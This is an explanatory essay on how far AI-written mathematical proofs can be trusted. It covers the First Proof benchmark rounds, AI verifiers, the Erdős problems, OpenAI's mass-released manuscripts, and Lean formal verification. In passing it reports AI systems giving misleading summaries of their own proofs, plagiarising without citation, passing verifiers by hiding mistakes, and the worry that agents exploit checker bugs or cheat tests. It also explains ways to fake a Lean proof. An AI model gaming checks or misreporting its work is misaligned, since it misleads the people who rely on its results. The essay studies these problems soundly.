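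Whether experiments could ever show if a model's reports of experience are accurate depends on what experience is. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, what it feels like to be in a state. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full account of access will leave nothing further to explain. If they are right, researchers could in principle test a report of experience as they test a report of an injected thought, by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too.

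Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, writing in the same collection, are less sure. They call the findings of Gurnee and colleagues the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models so far from research on the models' internal mechanisms, but they remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. If phenomenal consciousness is more than access to information, a model could pass every test of this kind and its reports would still be evidence only of what information it can use.

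## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

A mathematical proof, unlike a report of a feeling, sets out its grounds for other people to inspect. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number. Proofs in research papers work the same way, but they leave out most of the small steps because expert readers can fill them in. A written proof therefore relies on informal judgement, and mathematicians accept it when enough experts agree that each step follows.

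Gaps in a proof are hard to see because a bad step can look just like a good one. Let a and b be equal numbers other than zero. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling the common factor a − b gives a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1. The cancelling step divides by zero, but it looks like ordinary school algebra. In a research paper, such a mistake may be on page 60, or in another paper cited there.

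Experts can miss such mistakes or be unable to rule them out. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* reports that an audience applauded Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 before a reviewer found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, included hundreds of pages of text and computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, referees spent years on it but could not certify all of it.

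Readers used to be able to use the quality of a proof's writing as a rough first filter. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal." If nine in ten correct proofs read like professional work and only one in ten wrong ones did, good writing would have a likelihood ratio of 9. For a system that writes every proof in the same professional style, the ratio is 1.

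### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research, and challenged AI systems to solve them within about a week. The problems were lemmas, minor theorems used to prove a larger result. The mathematicians had proved all ten but had not published the proofs, so a system should not have been able to look them up.

Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that when the First Proof team tried its ten problems on AI systems, the systems produced confident proofs of all ten, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct. Because the systems claimed success every time, their confidence didn't help a reader tell the two correct proofs from the eight incorrect ones. A nearly identical proof of the ninth problem turned out to exist already. For the first problem, an old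 copy of its author's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the systems still failed to fill in the gaps.

OpenAI posted ten attempts by a model it had not released. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of them (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, as quoted in The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew the claim about problem 2 because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that the proof was wrong.

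If the other five are right, "a high chance" was a fair description, since five of the six proofs were correct. But there are no final expert verdicts to confirm this. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers did not grade the first round and left it to informal discussion.

OpenAI's staff also helped the model produce the six. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. The challenge's rules prohibited human mathematical input, and it is unclear how much of this help would count as such input. The mistake in problem 2 therefore remained after expert feedback as well as the model's own reasoning.

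### Two graded rounds

In the second round, in June 2026, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level problems, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

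A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), nine of whose authors had worked on one of the systems, cautions that this is not a 70% score for any single system. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the developers of another system, counts six passes for that system and four out of nine for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model it mainly used. First Proof's later figures imply seven and five, so the totals depend somewhat on how one counts, even with expert referees.

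The referees found that AI proofs often covered the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest step. Some justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or by citing a paper that did not contain the result. The amount of detail is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is correct, and a reader with little time is better off checking the hardest step first. A proof's summary can also be unreliable. One referee judged a solution essentially flawless even though its description of its own strategy was misleading at best.

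These scores probably understate how the systems would do on everyday lemmas. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several current models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the final ten. On the other hand, every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may have no proof that short.

The prompt that OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.5 Pro told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. A model that follows this instruction has no good way to report failure. In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers gave negative scores for wrong proofs and zero for no answer. If a right proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a system's chance of being right is p, its expected score is

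p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Submitting a proof is then worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above one half. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores.

| System | Models used | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
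| GPT-6 Astra, asked directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five problems. Three of the five proofs it submitted were correct, so its readers wasted less time on wrong proofs than readers of MerLean or Humanize did. But its proofs were no more reliable than those from GPT-6 Astra, which was right on seven of ten. A reader can't tell whether Siege was right to decline the other five problems without knowing how it would have done on them.

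With only ten problems, nine correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The scores are also an imperfect measure of progress, because both the problems and the scoring had changed since June. *From Solvers to Research* therefore advises against pooling the two rounds. The scores still show that a claimed proof from a leading system had become good evidence on problems of this kind, eight months after eight of ten confident proofs had been wrong.

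The referees marked citations and exposition as well as correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that a third of ProofCouncil's received negative scores for exposition. In June, one system adapted an earlier paper by the contributor Richard Schwartz, in parts line by line, without citing it. Its proof passed, although the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this.

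### Generating and verifying

ProofCouncil is a generate-and-verify system, which calls a model many times, with some calls writing proofs and others looking for mistakes in them. If the verifier finds a mistake, the system revises the proof or tries another approach. In October, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and produced two more correct proofs than a direct query to GPT-6 Astra, which cost $36. Each additional correct proof therefore cost about $926. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from more attempts.

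The verifier is an AI judge that reads the same informal text a human referee would. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for such verifiers from First Proof's second round. Referees had found 13 of the test's 16 proofs flawed and three correct. Because the verifiers could search the web, the researchers blocked the websites that held the referees' reports. They also added a separate check that each proof addressed the assigned problem.

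That test is demanding but very small. A verifier that judged all 16 proofs correctly could still have a true approval rate as low as 37% for correct proofs and as high as 21% for flawed ones. At those limits, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8.

The software around a verifier can also corrupt its verdicts. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrongly declared a problem solved and claimed that a known bound was too loose. Verifiers based on Gemini and GPT rejected the proof on its merits. A third, based on Claude, returned a technical error, which the system recorded as a rejection, so the record appeared to show three independent rejections instead of two. Treating errors as rejections is a sensible way to keep out bad proofs, but it can also discard good ones, and it distorts any verifier error rates computed from the record.

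Even a good verifier gives weak assurance if correct proofs are rare. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 20 of the proofs are correct. Its verifier passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones:

- correct proofs that pass: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- wrong proofs that pass: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- share of passing proofs that are correct: 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is much higher than the ratios for the AI judges in most of the earlier examples. It raises the probability that a proof is correct from 2% to 27%, so nearly three quarters of the proofs that reach a human reader are still wrong. For 90% of the passing proofs to be correct, the verifier could pass only two of the 980 wrong ones, or 0.2%.

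A second verifier with the same error rates would raise the share of correct proofs to 87% if its errors were independent of the first verifier's. The share would be lower if both verifiers tended to miss the same mistakes in proofs.

Repeated revision makes it more likely that a wrong proof will be accepted, as does picking an approved answer from several candidates. If a verifier accepts about 5% of wrong proofs and its errors are independent, at least one of 50 different wrong proofs will pass 92% of the time. A system that revises each proof in response to the verifier's objections may get a wrong proof accepted sooner, because it can remove the signs of a mistake without correcting it.

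### The Erdős problems

Google DeepMind has published the full counts of what happened to the results of one such search in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 the company ran Aletheia, an agent based on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked as open.

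| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's own verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The verifier was right about 63 of the 200 solutions (31.5%), close to the 27% in the invented example. Its error rates are unknown because nobody graded the attempts it did not pass. Even if all of those attempts were wrong, the verifier passed 137 of 625 wrong attempts, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of at most about 4.6. The verifier still made the study possible, because the team did not have enough experts to read 700 solutions.

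Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. In most cases, Aletheia had used the wrong meaning of a technical term, such as "convolution", which can refer to two different operations. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia solved problem 75, which was non-trivial, exactly as Erdős had stated it in a paper, but outside experts then told the team that his wording was flawed. A verifier that only checks whether each step follows will pass all of these solutions.

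Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended question, five pointed to a solution already in print, three rediscovered one, and five seemed new. The team had earlier counted nine as new, but the number fell as they and outside experts searched the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs. The team doesn't think any of the five would make a research paper on its own.

A problem's "open" label is weak evidence that nobody has solved it. On Bloom's website, it roughly means that at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, people at OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems labelled open there as new results by GPT-5, but the model had found them in the existing literature. Finding them was useful, and the proofs may all have been sound. The claim that GPT-5 had proved the results was false, and nobody can check who proved a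 result by reading the proof.

The same thing has since happened with Erdős problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a counterexample that settled the problem, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised it in the proof language Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues had found the same counterexample earlier and call the olympiad question a variant of Erdős's. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying its source.

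Success on the easy problems is weak evidence of success on the hard ones. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult problems from those still open in August 2026 and required a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. On problems like these, the 2% base rate in the example above is realistic, and a written proof that has passed only an informal verifier is more likely to be wrong than right.

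### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had received about 4,000 problems, so the claimed complete solutions cover about 6% of those it tried.

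OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a plus sign where there should have been a minus, or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument and a construction on which the other two depended. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300 (42%) had a formal proof in Lean, according to The Indian Express. The other 419 had only written arguments. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

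The 17 withdrawals and repairs amount to 2.4% of the manuscripts. This is a lower limit on the error rate, because few people can have read more than a handful of the manuscripts in four days. The three withdrawals also show that the manuscripts are not independent. For example, one manuscript claims to settle whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62 pages rely on two other new manuscripts that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the full proof would have a 73% chance of being sound.

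Outsiders can't estimate the error rate from OpenAI's own selection either. The company published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. For the rest, readers don't know how many wrong proofs the model produced or what check the published ones passed.

Several mathematicians objected to how OpenAI released the work. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that researchers should not have to check, without pay, a flood of unverified proofs that might not even be written for people to read. Melissa Lee's article for The Conversation, summarised in Russian by 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard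 to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. A referee can reasonably reject a proof for being unreadable, but its unreadability is only weak evidence about whether the theorem is true.

Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results. The model answered that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. But it may well give the same answer about any claim to have settled a famous problem, just as the AI reviewer rejected every draft. Its answer is therefore weak evidence until someone tests the model on surprising results that experts have confirmed.

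### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI held back the written version of its next major result. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but not of the mass gap. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company as saying that its models had finished the written proof on 9 September and a formal version on 16 October.

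The written proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that committee members had checked whether the formal version, about a million lines of Lean code, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but withheld the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Their confidence therefore came mainly from the formal check. It doesn't automatically extend to the written proof, because the written and formal versions can differ, as researchers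 found with OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

After further criticism, the committee released all 1,147 pages in late November. The manuscript also covers two more complicated theories that include matter particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, describes the committee's assessments of those parts as highly incomplete. Woit calls the manuscript "slop", but he took only a quick look at the part he criticises most harshly, so his verdict on its quality is weak evidence.

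His objection to the main claim is easier to check. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the prize problem, under which a weak form of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. He argues that OpenAI has proved only this weak form, so it has not solved half the problem, although its announcement implied that it had. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". Both could be right, since a result can be important without meeting the terms of the prize. As with the Erdős problems, the disagreement is about whether the theorem answers the intended question, so someone who accepts every step of the proof would still have to compare its final statement with the official description.

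## Proofs checked by computer

The physicists who vouched for the Yang–Mills proof relied on a program to check about a million lines of code. The code is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check step by step. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians soon began to use it.

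### A theorem in two lines

A complete Lean theorem can be this short:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  rfl
```

The statement comes between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", tells Lean to show that the two sides are the same. In Lean, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. If S means "the number after", then 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

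n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Using the second rule twice and then the first gives

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks whether each step of a proof is valid. Given the theorem 2 + 2 = 4, it works out both sides, gets the same number and accepts the theorem. It would reject 2 + 2 = 5 because the left side comes to 4, not 5.

`rfl` is a program that writes a more detailed proof, and the kernel checks only that proof. A mistake in `rfl` would therefore cause the kernel to reject the proof, not accept a false theorem. The same is true if an AI system writes the proof. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

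The false proof that 2 = 1 would fail in Lean. It cancels the factor a − b, which requires a proof that a − b is not zero, and no such proof exists because a equals b.

Every proof also starts from assumptions, called axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists the ones that a theorem uses. The theorem above uses none, while most advanced mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard ones. One of these makes two statements equal if they imply each other. An author can cheat by declaring the desired result as a new axiom, or by leaving the placeholder `sorry` where a step should be. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a `sorry` in one lemma lets everything built on that lemma pass the check. The list of axioms reveals both tricks.

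A reader who runs these checks doesn't need to know whether the proof's author is competent, honest or human. Selection is also much less of a problem than with an AI verifier, which will probably pass a wrong proof if it sees enough of them. A kernel without bugs passes no wrong proofs, even if an AI system submits a million. A rejection is much weaker evidence than a pass, because the kernel also rejects a correct argument with one small step missing.

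People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author means, whether a paper published with the code gives the same argument, whether the checker has bugs, and whether the result is new.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* shows why it is important to read the statement being proved. He wrote seven tiny files, all of which compile. One is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. The list of axioms exposes two of the six tricks, and running the kernel again over the compiled file exposes a third. The other three pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, because they change the meaning of a symbol or a word. For example, if a file defines its own "+" that always adds one too many, then 2 + 2 = 5 is true in that file, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

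### Reading the statement

A misstated theorem can also be an honest mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it as a statement, though the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A specialist would notice the mistake within seconds.

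Other statements are much harder to read. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the strongest evidence for them is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

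That argument works for mistakes that make a statement false, as in the Fermat example, because a false statement has no proof, but it doesn't work for mistakes that make a statement too easy. If someone accidentally stated Fermat's theorem only for n = 4, a case that Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a proof and the mistake would remain. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof, and tries again until Lean accepts them, is more likely to end up with an easy statement than with a false one.

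A formal proof may also establish less than the paper it comes with. Xena counted 290 manuscripts with Lean code among OpenAI's 722, but in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. That leaves about 252 main results with a formal proof, or 35% of those that OpenAI has not withdrawn, and people have not yet run all the tests on these.

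### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

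Alpöge published a four-page note on his website, alpo.ge, and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no ordinary proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose one such claim in a thousand is right. A verifier whose approval has a likelihood ratio of 18, as in the earlier example, would raise the probability to less than 2%. Raising it to 99% would take a ratio of about 99,000, so the checks would have to pass fewer than one false claim in 99,000. Nobody has tested them on that many claims, so 99% confidence would have to come from understanding how the checks work rather than from their track record.

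The day after the announcement, the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified both the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and its proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their joint post on the Lean community blog, expresses "full confidence" in the result.

The statement was the easiest part to trust, because Mathlib already contained it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal article 16 months earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit Alpöge's proof. In ordinary notation, it reads:

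for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

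Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The log covers these checks from the day of the announcement:

| Check | Problem that it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or missing steps | No errors |
| List the axioms | Added assumptions and placeholders | Only the three standard axioms |
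| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | All 8,322 identical |
| Run Lean's kernel again on every file | Steps that had bypassed the kernel | All files accepted |
| Run nanoda, a separately written kernel | Bugs in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof | Bugs in other checkers and flaws in Lean's logic | Accepted in about 3 minutes |

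Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the file because they didn't support one construction in it. This didn't indicate a mistake in the proof, and the joint statement a day later listed both among the checkers that had examined it.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also used it to repeat several of them. An Anthropic product therefore helped check a proof that another Anthropic product had helped find. This would matter if readers had only the agent's report, but Sutherland published the files and logs, Rubinstein published his scripts, and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

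These checks establish that the theorem follows from the axioms but explain hardly anything about why. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warned that his description of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". His description is therefore much weaker evidence than his code.

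News reports also repeated his claim that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this a joke and said the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that by the end of November one team had cut the code to some 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original. None of this affects the certificate, because unnecessary steps don't invalidate a proof.

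Rubinstein is trying to explain the argument in ordinary mathematics. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems. The draft derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code fills these thirteen gaps, but in a form that nobody has yet explained.

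Understanding also matters for claims that the certificate doesn't cover. The code proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects the method to prove a still wider version with more time. Other mathematicians can't assess this unverified judgement well until they know how the method works.

### When the paper and the code differ

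Readers often want to know whether a written proof is correct, as well as whether its theorem is true. Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why a successful translation may provide no evidence about whether the written proof is correct.

They start with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this wrong proof and asked for a Lean version:

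x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0, since both factors are nonnegative

The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0, the left side is 1 and the product is −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the claim is true. The model found this factorisation and wrote a correct Lean proof, which compiled. A user who saw only that the "translation" had compiled would have wrongly concluded that the original proof was sound.

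The usual procedure makes it likely that the Lean proof will depart from the written one. The AI system writes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the Lean proof follows the written one, and if the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. If the system can prove the theorem without help, Lean is equally likely to accept its proof whether the written proof is right or wrong, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the written proof. If the system could prove the theorem only by following a good written proof, acceptance is some evidence that most of the written proof was right.

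OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is a much harder case. The company announced in September 2026 that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ.

One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns an operation N that measures how fast a function F changes in a fixed direction, and the inverse operation N⁻¹. The paper and the code bound the size of the result as follows, counting its derivatives up to order m:

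paper: size of N⁻¹F with m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F with m + 4 derivatives

Lean: size of N⁻¹F with m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F with m + 5 derivatives

The Lean version needs control over one more derivative of F, so it proves less. The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. One can write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k in two dimensions. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4). Undoing N can multiply each wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k| to the power m. The total exponent is

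−(m + 4) + 1 + m = −3

In two dimensions, such a series has a finite sum if the terms fall faster than |k|⁻², so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof instead uses a series with exponent −4, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

F is smooth here, so it has derivatives of every order, and a fifth is always available. The weaker bound is evidently sufficient for the final theorem, since the Lean proof compiles. The paper's argument for four derivatives appears sound, but a person has to check it by hand because the Lean code doesn't.

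A second mismatch is more substantial. The code uses a different method from the paper to bound the effect of pressure, and its bound includes a quantity that the paper's doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, so the code can't support that step of the paper.

They also asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages, and it found the same discrepancies. Its agreement alone would be weak evidence, because they had told it they were concerned about a mistranslation. But they quote the code, so anyone with enough training can check the discrepancies.

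Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that the code doesn't guarantee the paper's intermediate steps, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review. In its repository, OpenAI describes the code as formalising the "results" in the paper. If "results" means only the main theorems, the mismatches don't contradict that description, but a reader could easily take it to include the lemmas.

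### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivially true if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every natural number, then n and r don't exist, and the remark has no clear meaning.

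The equation x + y − n = 0 always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark as 4 = 4.

The mathematics of Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no program can decide, for every equation, whether n exists. This would remain impossible even with a device that solved the halting problem, which asks whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to still harder questions. They conclude that faithful translation is so hard that no finite level of a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty contains it.

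This theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect automatic translator, but it is about a translator that must handle every possible text, so it gives no error rate for real papers. It would also apply to human translators, unless people can solve problems that no program can. A translator doesn't always have to decide whether n exists. It could write "if there is a smallest such n, then …", or make the existence of n part of the claim, and leave that question to whoever tries to prove it.

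Experience with textbooks is more direct evidence. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. In its paper, Meta claimed to have covered 56% of the target statements in one book. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked through the translation of that book and concluded that none of its statements was accurate. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. Those systems may have shared the translator's mistakes, which the kernel couldn't catch because it only checks proofs.

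Translation works better when people control the statements. For Maryna Viazovska's proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, mathematicians planned the 8-dimensional proof in detail and translated part of it into Lean themselves. An AI system called Gauss then helped finish that case in five days and completed the 24-dimensional case, more than 200,000 lines, in two weeks, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

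A mistranslated definition does more harm in a shared library than in a single paper, because later theorems build on it. Those theorems may all have valid proofs and yet be about the wrong object. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Bugs in the checker

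A kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, both Lean's kernel and a second checker accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of unrelated bugs. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd.

Users of Lean had relied on separately written checkers because a bug in one was unlikely to be in another. If each of two checkers accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both accept only one in a million. This calculation applies only if faulty proofs arise by accident. Someone can deliberately search until they find a bug in each checker, then write a single file that exploits both bugs, even if they are unrelated.

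Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that few serious bugs had come to light over many years, until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug when it was supposed to write a proof. Breitner has seen no agent try this without being asked, though he has seen publicity stunts that suggested otherwise. Agents have cheated on software tests, so the worry is reasonable even without a confirmed case.

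Fixing the bugs behind the Collatz disproof did not rule out others. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. They also simplified the logic that a checker has to implement. Breitner thinks the real solution is a verified checker, one formally proved never to accept a proof of a false statement.

In his first attempt, which he started at the end of July, he used Claude to modify an existing checker so that it justified each step in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. For instance, if the checker simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. His later checker, con-leche, has a correctness proof for the program as a whole, so it doesn't need to justify each step every time it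 runs.

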